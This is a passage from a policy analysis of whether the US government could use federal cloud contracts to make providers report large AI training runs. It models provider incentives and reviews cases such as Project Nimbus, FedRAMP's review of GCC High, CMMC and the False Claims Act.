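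These figures include ordinary storage and databases. AI services make up only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Chip ownership is a better guide to who could enforce a compute condition, and Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips Google designed itself. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

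| Provider | Share of cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 17% |
| Google | 16% | 25% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 65% | 60% |

Concentration makes a condition easier to negotiate, because four agreements would cover about 60% of the world's AI compute. Banking, the usual model for customer checks, is much less concentrated. According to Ramzanali, the three largest US commercial banks hold 35% of the market.

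But concentration also makes each provider harder to replace. An agency could replace one of forty small suppliers by buying from the others, but if Amazon refused the government's conditions, three companies would have to take over its federal work and the agencies would have to rebuild their systems. Eyre suggested requiring agencies to buy from several cloud providers, mainly to avoid dependence on one. That rule would also make a threat to drop a provider more believable.

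Cloud providers would have to decide separately whether to accept a compute condition. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers had broken competition law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the local government raised the lawyers' fees. Cloud companies that agreed to reject a condition together would risk a similar case. The government, though, can offer them all the same terms.

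### Two competing providers

Suppose two providers each have the invented figures used earlier, with $5 billion a year from agencies, $150 billion from private customers, a 30% profit margin and a compliance cost of $0.1 billion. The private figure is realistic, since Haranas reports that Microsoft's Azure brings in $133 billion a year at its current rate and Amazon's cloud business $184 billion.

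If both providers accept the condition, each loses 1% of its private revenue, because some tenants move to a specialist AI cloud or build their own data centres. If only one accepts, it takes over the other's federal sales but loses a share *s* of its private revenue to the provider that refused. If both refuse, both lose their federal business.

Each provider's profit, in billions of dollars and compared with having no federal customers and keeping all its private ones, is:

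- both accept: 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.45 = 0.95 each
- one accepts: 3.0 − 0.1 − 45*s* for that provider, and 45*s* for the one that refuses
- both refuse: 0 each

The 45 is the provider's total profit from private customers. If *s* is 5%, the results are:

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | A 0.95, B 0.95 | A 0.65, B 2.25 |
| A refuses | A 2.25, B 0.65 | 0 each |

If provider B accepts the conditions, provider A earns more by refusing them, because the tenants leaving B are worth more to A than its federal customers. If B refuses, A earns more by accepting and collecting all the federal business. In the stable outcome, exactly one provider accepts, and the tenants the government most wanted to check move to the other.

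Both providers accept only if 45*s* is less than 0.95, so *s* must be below about 2.1%. This limit equals the 3.1% of private revenue a provider could lose and still accept in the single-provider test, minus the 1% it loses even when its rival also accepts.

| Private revenue that moves to a lone refuser | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1% | Both accept |
| 2.1% to 6.4% | One accepts |
| Above 6.4% | Neither accepts |

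In the middle range, each provider wants the other to accept, which economists call a game of chicken. If one provider announces early and convincingly that it will never accept the condition, its rival must choose between $0.65 billion and nothing. The government should therefore expect early, emphatic refusals, some of which may be bluffs.

The providers might also have to decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. At *s* = 5%, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to accept with a probability of one third. Both would then accept one time in nine, and both would refuse four times in nine. Real companies don't choose at random, but the calculation shows how easily both could refuse a simultaneous offer.

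Adding providers increases the temptation to refuse the conditions, because a provider gains more by refusing when more of its rivals have accepted. With four equal providers, a lone refuser could attract tenants from three rivals. If each rival lost 5% of its private revenue, the refuser would gain $6.75 billion in profit, compared with $0.95 billion from accepting along with the others. All four would accept only if the share of private revenue lost (*s*) were below about 0.7%.

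### What would change the result

#### The same terms for everyone

Identical wording in every contract prevents a provider from bargaining for a weaker version, as suppliers did when the Pentagon negotiated separately with Anthropic and its rivals. But a provider can still gain by refusing the terms. In the example, the provider that refused faced the same terms as its competitor and still earned $2.25 billion.

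The government could remove that reward by delaying the duties. Providers would sign the clause now, but would not have to start checking tenants until all the named providers had signed. A provider that refused would lose its federal contracts immediately. Tenants would have no reason to leave a provider that had signed, so the one that refused would earn nothing instead of $2.25 billion. Accepting would be the better choice whatever the other provider did.

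A weakness of this arrangement is that one company could stop the duties from ever starting by refusing to sign. The providers that had signed would welcome this, since they would share its federal business without having to check anyone. The list should therefore contain only companies that would be hurt by losing their federal sales. A specialist AI cloud with hardly any federal sales could block the whole scheme and lose almost nothing.

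#### A higher price for refusing

The government could also threaten the refuser's other sales to agencies. At *s* = 5%, refusing is worth $1.3 billion more than accepting when the other provider accepts. To offset that at a 30% margin, the government would have to put another $4.3 billion of the refuser's sales at risk, nearly as much as the cloud contracts. Microsoft and Oracle sell agencies a lot of ordinary software that the government could threaten to drop. But replacing Microsoft's office software across the government would be at least as disruptive as switching cloud providers.

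The opposite problem is more likely. Suppose agencies could move only a fifth of their work away from a provider that refused the condition. A provider that accepted alone would gain $0.3 billion of profit from its rival's federal customers and lose $2.25 billion from its own tenants, leaving it $0.55 billion worse off than a company with no federal business. The provider that refused would earn $3.45 billion. Each provider would then do better by refusing, whatever its rival did, and the condition would fail completely.

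#### Tenants who cannot easily move

*s* is smaller if tenants find it hard to switch. A chip shortage makes switching harder, because the refuser needs spare chips to serve its new customers. In the two-provider example, the refuser would gain $7.5 billion of private revenue. At $2 per chip-hour, it would need about 428,000 spare H100s. A lone refuser among four providers would need almost 1.3 million.

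Spare AI computing capacity was scarce in 2026. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* relays a report that Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips sitting in warehouses because it lacked the power and other necessities to run them. *算力焦慮 新興雲端業者突圍 資金挑ＡＩ贏家 全球市場不再由四大巨頭主導*, a Taiwanese article by 周, reports that when the specialist AI cloud Nebius auctioned capacity for the first time, it got 15% more than the highest price previously quoted for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If no provider has spare capacity, a customer might well accept an identity check.

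The shortage of computing power won't last forever. Analysts expect new data centres to add 51 gigawatts outside China in 2027, about twice the amount expected for 2026, and three-quarters of the projects are already under construction. The largest customers can also switch providers most easily. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic already splits its work between Google's and Amazon's chips, and that OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer that has already adapted its software to two clouds can put more of its next training run in whichever one scrutinises it less.

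Long leases delay tenants' moves to competing providers. A tenant with two years left on its contract would have to pay for the old chips as well as the new ones if it moved. So a condition might appear to hold for a year or two and then weaken as leases expire. Officials who judged it by how many tenants left in the first year would be too optimistic.

### Google and the Pentagon

The best-known case of a cloud company refusing government work is Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined in 2017, and in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later provided the programme's main software.

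In October 2018 Google also dropped out of bidding for the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure that the work would comply with its new AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for some of it. JEDI could have been worth $1 billion a year, when Google's whole cloud business was earning about $1 billion a quarter. But Google was not the favourite to win, so it probably gave up much less than the contract's full value.

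Google's refusal doesn't fit the two-provider example very well, because Google was trying to keep engineers it needed for far more profitable work, not to attract tenants from Amazon. A realistic test would include the risk of upsetting staff, which could help or hurt a compute condition. Employees who objected to drone targeting might support checks on who trains dangerous models but might oppose sending customers' names to the government.

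Google's refusal also wasn't permanent. In December 2022 it became one of four companies on the Pentagon's next cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons. Google could make and withdraw that promise on its own, which is a reason to prefer a contract term to a voluntary commitment, although contracts also expire.

#### One winner or four

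The Pentagon planned to give its JEDI cloud contract to a single company. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility toward the company had influenced the decision. A judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, after spending years on the process and getting almost no cloud services from it.

A contract with one winner gives bidders a strong reason to accept its terms, because the losers get nothing. But a compute condition in such a contract binds only the winner, so every other provider can rent chips to the winner's dissatisfied tenants. This is the worst outcome in the example, and the government would have caused it by choosing a single-winner contract.

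The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract (JWCC), under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders. The Pentagon could offer all four the same compute clause at the same time. If one refused, the other three could take its future orders, but they could not easily take over its existing work.

But the money at stake for each company is smaller. The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion and allows orders until June 2028, five and a half years after the award. If the Pentagon spent all of it, each provider would receive an average of about $0.4 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of Amazon's current cloud revenue. Amazon's share of the Pentagon's orders would not by itself persuade it to police its private tenants.

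The Pentagon has been planning a successor, known as JWCC Next. Writing the condition into the new contract would be easier than adding it to the old one, because bidders would know the terms before agencies came to depend on their services. If the successor admitted specialist AI clouds, the condition would cover some of the providers that tenants would otherwise move to. Those companies would also gain federal business worth protecting, which most of them now lack.

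### When a government forbids refusal

Israel has used a cloud contract to limit what providers can refuse. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military. Israeli officials said at the time that the terms barred the companies from shutting down services in response to boycott pressure or choosing which government bodies to serve.

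In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on documents from the negotiations. According to the documents, Google and Amazon could not suspend or restrict Israel's use of the services even if it broke their ordinary terms of use. The reports also described a secret signal the companies would use to tell Israel that they had given its data to a foreign court. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations. Microsoft had also bid, and reportedly hurt its chances by rejecting some of Israel's demands.

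Nimbus shows that a buyer with a modest contract can get two of the largest cloud companies, Google and Amazon, to give up an important power over their own services. This supports the idea that providers will accept unwelcome terms when every bidder faces them and refusing would probably mean losing the contract. However, the terms cover only the service sold to Israel, so the companies lost no private tenants over them, and *s* in the example was close to zero. The harm to the companies came from staff protests, after which Google dismissed dozens of employees. A company-wide compute condition would be much more expensive.

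The contract also raises a problem that the example leaves out. A provider that has had to promise one government never to cut it off can't promise another government that it will cut off every large customer that breaks the rules. A US condition covering all data centres worldwide would have to exempt foreign governments or require providers to break contracts with them. Other governments may also want terms like Israel's once they see the conditions the US sets for its cloud suppliers.

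#### Microsoft's cut-off

In August 2025 the same three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians, and it opened a review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

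Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's files. It relied on its own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Heim and colleagues want providers to do something similar with AI developers, drawing conclusions from billing and usage data without reading the content. So a large provider can investigate a powerful customer this way and cut off part of its service.

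The case is less encouraging about detection. Microsoft had the usage records but examined them properly only after a newspaper investigation prompted it to. An earlier review that year had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft earned money from the customer and answered to no outside body, so a compute condition that let providers decide when to investigate could fail in the same way.

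The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon. If this is right, the unit lost a supplier but could continue its activity. The Pentagon similarly replaced Anthropic with rivals. Any large provider can supply storage, so one company's refusal is little more than an inconvenience. A developer that needs several hundred thousand chips for months would have fewer alternatives.

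### Who stays outside

Even if all four large providers accepted a company-wide condition, it would not cover every owner of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The table divides that total among the main groups of owners. The SpaceX figure is the compute its AI business, formerly xAI, was using at the time, most of which it owned.

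| Owner | H100-equivalents, millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four large providers | 12 | 60% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |
| SpaceX | 0.6 | 3% |
| Everyone else, including specialist AI clouds | 4 | 21% |

A condition that bound only the four companies would leave out about 40% of the world's AI compute. This figure is rough because Epoch AI does not count chips smuggled into China and assigns some jointly owned data centres to a single company. A condition that also covered chips providers rent from others would reach a little further, since Microsoft rents some capacity from specialist clouds and rents it out to its own customers.

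#### Specialist AI clouds

Specialist AI clouds are the most convenient alternative for a tenant that wants to avoid checks. They offer the same Nvidia chips, and most have little federal business to lose. CoreWeave's revenue rose 112% in a year to $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers had signed contracts for another $104 billion of services, including new deals with Meta and Anthropic. Nebius had $40 billion of such contracts, according to 周.

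Those contracts also show that much of the capacity is already taken. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have been nearly 30% of the capacity in the table's last row, which includes chips owned by universities, governments and ordinary companies. A developer of that size could not have moved there quickly, but one that needed 40,000 chips probably could have.

Gartner, a research company, has predicted that 80% of independent specialist clouds will close by the end of the decade because spending on AI data centres far exceeds revenue. If larger companies buy the failed firms' chips, a condition on large providers would cover more of the world's compute. Until then, though, a struggling firm has good reason to take any customer it can find.

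#### SpaceX

SpaceX has very quickly become a large alternative. Its AI unit earned $7.6 billion in its latest reported quarter, mostly by renting computing power to Anthropic, Google and others, according to The Daily Upside. That is almost three times CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue. Synergy now ranks SpaceX sixth among cloud companies worldwide, with 3% of the market.

SpaceX might sell agencies little or no cloud computing, so a clause in cloud contracts might not cover it. But it launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA, so a condition on any federal contractor owning more than a set number of AI chips would cover it, just as the Huawei ban covers contractors that sell desks. To enforce that condition, the government would have to threaten to stop buying from its main supplier of rocket launches, and it is not clear that the government could do without those launches.

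#### Companies with their own data centres

Meta owns more AI compute than Oracle but has no cloud division, so the government cannot use cloud contracts to bargain with it. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2026 that Meta was considering renting out spare capacity, according to 周. If it does, tenants will have another provider to choose from, and that provider will have little federal revenue at risk.

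Developers that now rent computing power may also start to buy their own hardware. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were interested in doing so and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Google already sells its chips to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to its record cloud revenue in the third quarter. A developer that disliked Google's tenant checks could therefore buy the chips from Google and run them in its own building, where the condition would no longer cover them. Google would still earn revenue from the sale. A drafter could close this gap only by extending the duties to companies that buy chips, which would take the clause beyond cloud services.

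#### Foreign clouds

Chinese companies own about 5% of AI compute, and Alibaba has about 4% of the worldwide cloud market. Few American developers would train a valuable model with a Chinese provider, given the political risk and the shortage of advanced chips. Providers based in friendly countries are more plausible alternatives. Nebius, for example, has its headquarters in the Netherlands and rents out the same Nvidia hardware as its American rivals.

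Heim and colleagues thought oversight through cloud providers would depend on several countries adopting it, since AI work would otherwise move to places with looser rules. They also warned that the rules could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. But they expected the effect on competition to be small, because the duties would apply only to very large customers. That is reasonable given how few customers would be affected, but less convincing given how much those customers spend, since Epoch AI says OpenAI alone committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

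#### Measuring what matters

The 40% figure may overstate the gap for the largest developers. At the end of 2025, Meta and SpaceX, which mostly used their own chips, accounted for 26% of the compute used by the five leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the other 74% and relied mainly on the four large providers. True coverage would have been slightly below 74% because CoreWeave supplied some of OpenAI's compute. DeepMind used more than a third of the covered compute, and Google would have been checking itself for that share.

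The figure understates the gap for smaller developers. The 8 million H100-equivalents outside the four large providers could supply more than 200 runs at the 10^26 threshold at once, at 38,000 chips each, if they were in large enough clusters. If only 1% of that capacity were free to rent, it could still supply two runs. A condition on the large providers would therefore cover developers that need a million chips much better than those that need 40,000.

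The share of AI compute outside the largest owners could rise or fall. The five largest, including Meta, increased their portion of the world's AI compute during 2024 and 2025. But in the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia said that its other customers were growing faster, and the same five accounted for only a little over half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design, so the five companies' share of all new compute is probably higher. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lost cloud market share during 2026, which suggests that tenants were already finding other suppliers without a compute condition to push them.

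## How a government could check and enforce the conditions

A provider that openly refuses a compute condition gives up its federal sales, but one that signs the condition and quietly ignores it could keep those sales, along with the tenants who dislike the reports. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, enough to slightly exceed 10^26 operations, and the provider never files the report its contract requires. The table shows what the government could find out with its usual tools.

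| Tool | What it could find |
|---|---|
| Self-certification | Nothing, though the provider would have to put a false statement in writing |
| Outside assessment | A customer with no matching report, if the assessor sees all the invoices |
| Continuous monitoring | The same mismatch within days, if the automatic data cover every site |
| Inspection | Chips or customers that the provider never declared |
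| Withheld payment, termination or exclusion from new contracts | Nothing by themselves |
| False Claims Act lawsuit | Whatever a whistleblower or a subpoena brings out |

No agency has tried to check or enforce such conditions on private tenants' training runs. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where the government has spent years trying to find out whether its contractors do what they promise.

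### Taking the contractor's word

The cheapest check is a signed statement, which is how the Defense Department first policed its suppliers' cybersecurity. Suppliers that held sensitive information had to follow 110 security controls from a NIST standard, SP 800-171. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit in which some of these suppliers had not enforced strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

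A contractor may also leave a figure in place after learning that it is wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence firm, told the department in January 2021 that it scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the true score at −142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case, according to the Justice Department.

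A cloud provider could hide a training run without writing anything obviously false. Unless the clause fixes the utilisation figure, the provider could assume 30% instead of 34%. This would lower the developer's calculated total from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

### The Pentagon's move to outside assessment, and its retreat

The department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to replace contractors' own statements with an inspection, and later simplified it to three levels. Level 2 covers all 110 controls, and Level 3 adds protection against more advanced attackers, according to Smith's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (2026). Some contracts began requiring self-assessments in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow on November 10, 2026.

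On July 13, 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration put some firms' costs at close to $600,000, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. There was also a shortage of assessors. Smith cites a GAO finding that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, while only 92 firms were authorised to assess them at the end of 2025, or roughly 870 contractors for each firm.

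The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the programme should rely less on assessments at a single point in time. A September memo directed contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirement from contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The pause was still in force on November 18, when small contractors testified in Congress. One, who runs a five-person company, had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

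For now contractors must still assess themselves, post their scores and affirm them every year, and the government inspects a few of them.

The reasons for the pause mostly don't apply to a compute condition. Four large providers would not overwhelm 92 assessors, and $600,000 is trivial to Amazon. But the pause is still a political warning, because one announcement stopped a process that had taken about seven years to get from the 2019 audit to the eve of compulsory outside assessment.

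Private pressure has kept some of the programme going. In a summer survey by Redspin, an assessment firm with a commercial interest in the answer, 78% of defence contractors said they already had outside certification or were still working towards it. Only 23% of prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Prime contractors have their own reasons to want secure subcontractors. But private customers seem unlikely to insist that Microsoft report on its other customers, so a compute condition would probably collapse if the government stopped enforcing it.

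### When the provider hires the assessor

FedRAMP's review of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a Microsoft suite for sensitive government data, is an example of an outside assessment of a large provider. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed the review from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and passed it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data travels between servers and where the system encrypts it. They started with email as a test case but never got the detail they wanted, even for that. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director then ended the review and told the company to start again.

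Microsoft and the Justice Department objected together, and the department's chief information officer criticised FedRAMP's work at a meeting that December. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team examined only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging its security. FedRAMP approved the suite anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a warning about unknown risks.

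Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions of the approval. Its representative argued that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so the company could not know what FedRAMP would accept. That complaint is fair if there was no standard, but former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. A compute clause should specify the records an assessor will ask for.

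Microsoft hired and paid the two firms that assessed the product, Coalfire and Kratos, as the rules require. According to a former reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product properly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it privately about concerns they were unwilling to raise with the client, which suggests it did not expect their official reports to be candid.

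In the training-run example, an assessor could discover the missing report by comparing a list of invoices with a list of reports, which is much simpler than tracing encryption through decades-old software. But the provider could still hand over an incomplete list, and an assessor that wanted the provider to hire it again might not press for the rest. The government could reduce that conflict of interest by choosing the assessor and paying it from a fee shared by all the providers. It would also need staff who understand the results. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, and GSA now describes the program's role as making sure agencies have enough information rather than deciding whether a service is secure.

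### Monitoring and inspection

A security plan can be accurate and still omit important facts. For about a decade, Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had cleared Americans, called "digital escorts", supervise the engineers. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing.

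Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page plan that the company had submitted that February. The plan said that an escort would accompany "non-screened personnel" who needed access, but did not mention that some of these people were foreigners working abroad. The Pentagon's IT agency had accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

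A compute report could fail in the same way. A provider might list 40,000 chips under "internal research" without adding that a developer it partly owns was using them. The clause would have to require the provider to report who controls the people running the job and who will own the resulting model.

Continuous monitoring would replace the annual plan with automatic data. This suits training runs, which may last only 90 days. An assessor who visited once a year and looked only at current activity would have about one chance in four of arriving during the run. A daily feed of how many chips each tenant holds would show the 40,000 chips as soon as the lease began. But the provider would produce the feed, so the government would also need figures from another source.

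Inspectors could check a provider's data feed against records of chip deliveries and electricity use. If Nvidia's sales records show 240,000 chips at a provider's sites and the feed accounts for 200,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 40,000. A cluster of 40,000 H100s also draws more than 50 megawatts before cooling, which the local utility will have metered. These totals can't show who is using the chips, and Nvidia's records would not cover the processors that Google designs for itself. But a dishonest provider would have to invent a customer for the missing chips, which is riskier than leaving them out of the feed.

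A company-wide condition would need its own inspection right, because when a company sells commercial services to agencies, GAO can examine only the records directly related to the contract. In October 2023 the FAR Council proposed broader access for cybersecurity. Contractors would have had to report incidents within eight hours and give the purchasing agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency full access to the affected systems and staff. A companion proposal would have standardised the security terms for systems that contractors run for agencies, including cloud services. The Council had finalised neither rule when it began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025. The rewrite is meant to cut requirements, so the two rules seem unlikely to return in their original form.

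In a September 2026 memo, the Pentagon also told officials to accept an independent accounting firm's certification in place of some of the department's own reviews. The memo proposes applying the government's special accounting rules only to the contracts they cover, rather than across a company, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*. A right to inspect computing power across a whole company would run counter to this approach.

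### From a warning letter to exclusion

When officials find that a report is missing, the mildest formal penalty is to withhold money. The Pentagon can already withhold 5% of some payments when a contractor's accounting or purchasing system has serious faults. For the invented provider described earlier, with $5 billion a year in federal sales, that would be $250 million. The provider gets the money back after fixing the problem, so a year's delay would cost it only the interest, or $12.5 million at a 5% rate.

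At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 chips bring in about $173 million over 90 days, or about $52 million of profit at a 30% margin. A provider that expected the developer to leave rather than accept a report would therefore still make more money by hiding the run, even after paying the penalty. A penalty that grew with the size of the hidden run would deter it better.

Termination is more serious, and an agency normally sends a "cure notice" first, which gives the contractor a deadline to fix the problem. The government can also debar a company, which usually excludes it from new contracts across the executive branch for up to three years. The company must get notice and a chance to respond. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not taken these steps when it blacklisted Anthropic. Debarment need not interrupt public services, because agencies may let existing contracts run and can make exceptions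 for compelling reasons. That flexibility also makes debarment a weaker threat to a provider that agencies can't do without.

The Pentagon's response to the digital escorts was milder than any of these. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a two-week review of cloud contracts, The Japan Times (2025) reported, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work the same day. In August he announced a "letter of concern", which ranks below a cure notice, about a "breach of trust". He also ordered an outside audit of the programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security, according to ProPublica. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* reports that Hegseth expected other contractors to end similar practices. In September the Pentagon formally banned its technology vendors from using personnel based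 in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

The government got the practice stopped within days of the first article and turned one company's concession into a rule for all its vendors. So it has some power over a large provider, at least when the bad publicity is severe and the fix is cheap. Microsoft could assign the work to engineers elsewhere, but it would have more reason to resist an order to drop a tenant that pays it billions of dollars. The Pentagon has announced neither the audit's findings nor any financial penalty.

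#### Would an agency cut off its own provider?

An agency probably would not enforce the conditions against a provider it depended on as heavily as the Justice Department depended on GCC High. Officials there had put the product into use across the department before FedRAMP finished reviewing it, and would have had to explain a rejection. They ended up arguing for the supplier. Defence contractors such as Boeing had also bought it, and some worried that they would be breaking their own contracts if FedRAMP rejected it.

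Anthropic was easier to drop because rivals were ready to take over its work and an AI model is simpler to replace than a department's email system.

Smaller threats would therefore be more believable. The Pentagon, for example, could stop placing new cloud orders with a provider that had hidden a training run, while keeping its existing contracts in place. An agency could also let its services expire one at a time instead of renewing them. The officials who judge a breach should probably not work for the provider's biggest customer, or they will face the same pressure as Justice Department officials.

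### The False Claims Act

The U.S. False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

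The reward for whistleblowers may be the government's best chance of finding a hidden training run. Large clusters need engineers, account managers and billing staff, any of whom might notice that a report is missing. A whistleblower started the MORSECORP case.

In October 2021 the Justice Department began an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. On November 3, 2026, it announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies billed it between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they did not meet its security requirements. They allegedly lacked proper security plans for much of that time, submitted inaccurate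 assessments and stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider that did not meet the FedRAMP standard. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

That last point would help in a compute case, because prosecutors might not have to show that the hidden model had hurt anyone. The Act also covers people who cause someone else to submit a false claim, so a tenant that lied to its provider about a training run might be liable, though this would be a new use of the law.

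How far the Act would deter a provider depends on how a court measured the government's loss:

| Basis for the penalty | Amount | Compared with $52 million profit from the run |
|---|---|---|
| A settlement the size of ILC Dover's | $13 million | One quarter |
| No loss, but 1,000 false invoices at $28,000 each | $28 million | About half |
| Three times a year's federal payments of $5 billion | $15 billion | Almost 290 times |

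The provider would argue that agencies had received all the storage they paid for and so had lost nothing. The government would answer that it would not have bought from a provider that hid training runs. If the government won with that argument, even a 1% chance of getting caught would make the deception not worth the risk. If that argument failed, some providers might treat the penalties as a business expense.

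The government also has to prove that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying in full while knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that found a missing report but kept paying because it needed the service would weaken any later lawsuit. FedRAMP's decision to approve GCC High with known gaps would create a similar problem. The FAR Council's 2023 incident-reporting proposal would have declared compliance material in the contract itself. A compute clause could do the same, though a court would still look at how agencies behaved.

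Prosecutors can also charge individuals. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, who allegedly hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case over GCC High.

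### Providers with a stake in the tenant

The $52 million figure assumes the provider earns only rent, but some providers have also invested in their tenants. Suppose this one owned 10% of the developer and the new model added $5 billion to the developer's value. The provider's stake would gain $500 million, nearly ten times its profit on the chips, so the provider would have much more reason to hide the run from officials who might delay it.

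A provider that competes with a tenant has the opposite temptation, to report the tenant over trivial discrepancies or hold back chips under the pretext of a long investigation. Heim and colleagues note that American and British competition authorities were already examining the ties between large cloud companies and AI developers, though over market power rather than safety reporting.

The simplest check, examining invoices, does not work when a cloud provider trains its own model. Google, for example, does not invoice Google DeepMind. A contract clause would have to require equivalent internal records of which team used which chips.

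A partial remedy is to require the developer to report each large run directly to the Commerce Department, so that officials could compare its figures with the provider's. A difference would show that at least one of them was wrong. The two companies could collude to submit matching false reports, but each would then depend on the other's staff to keep the secret. Because the developer has no contract with the government, its lease would have to require the reports.

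Officials can have conflicts as well. The Justice Department official who approved GCC High joined Microsoft in 2025, and so did Lisa Monaco, who had launched the cyber-fraud initiative as deputy attorney general. Microsoft told ProPublica that both hirings followed the ethics rules, that the first had no connection to GCC High and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. A compute condition would give officials information about a developer that its rivals would want, so a waiting period before those officials could join a rival would be sensible.

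### What tenants can reasonably keep secret

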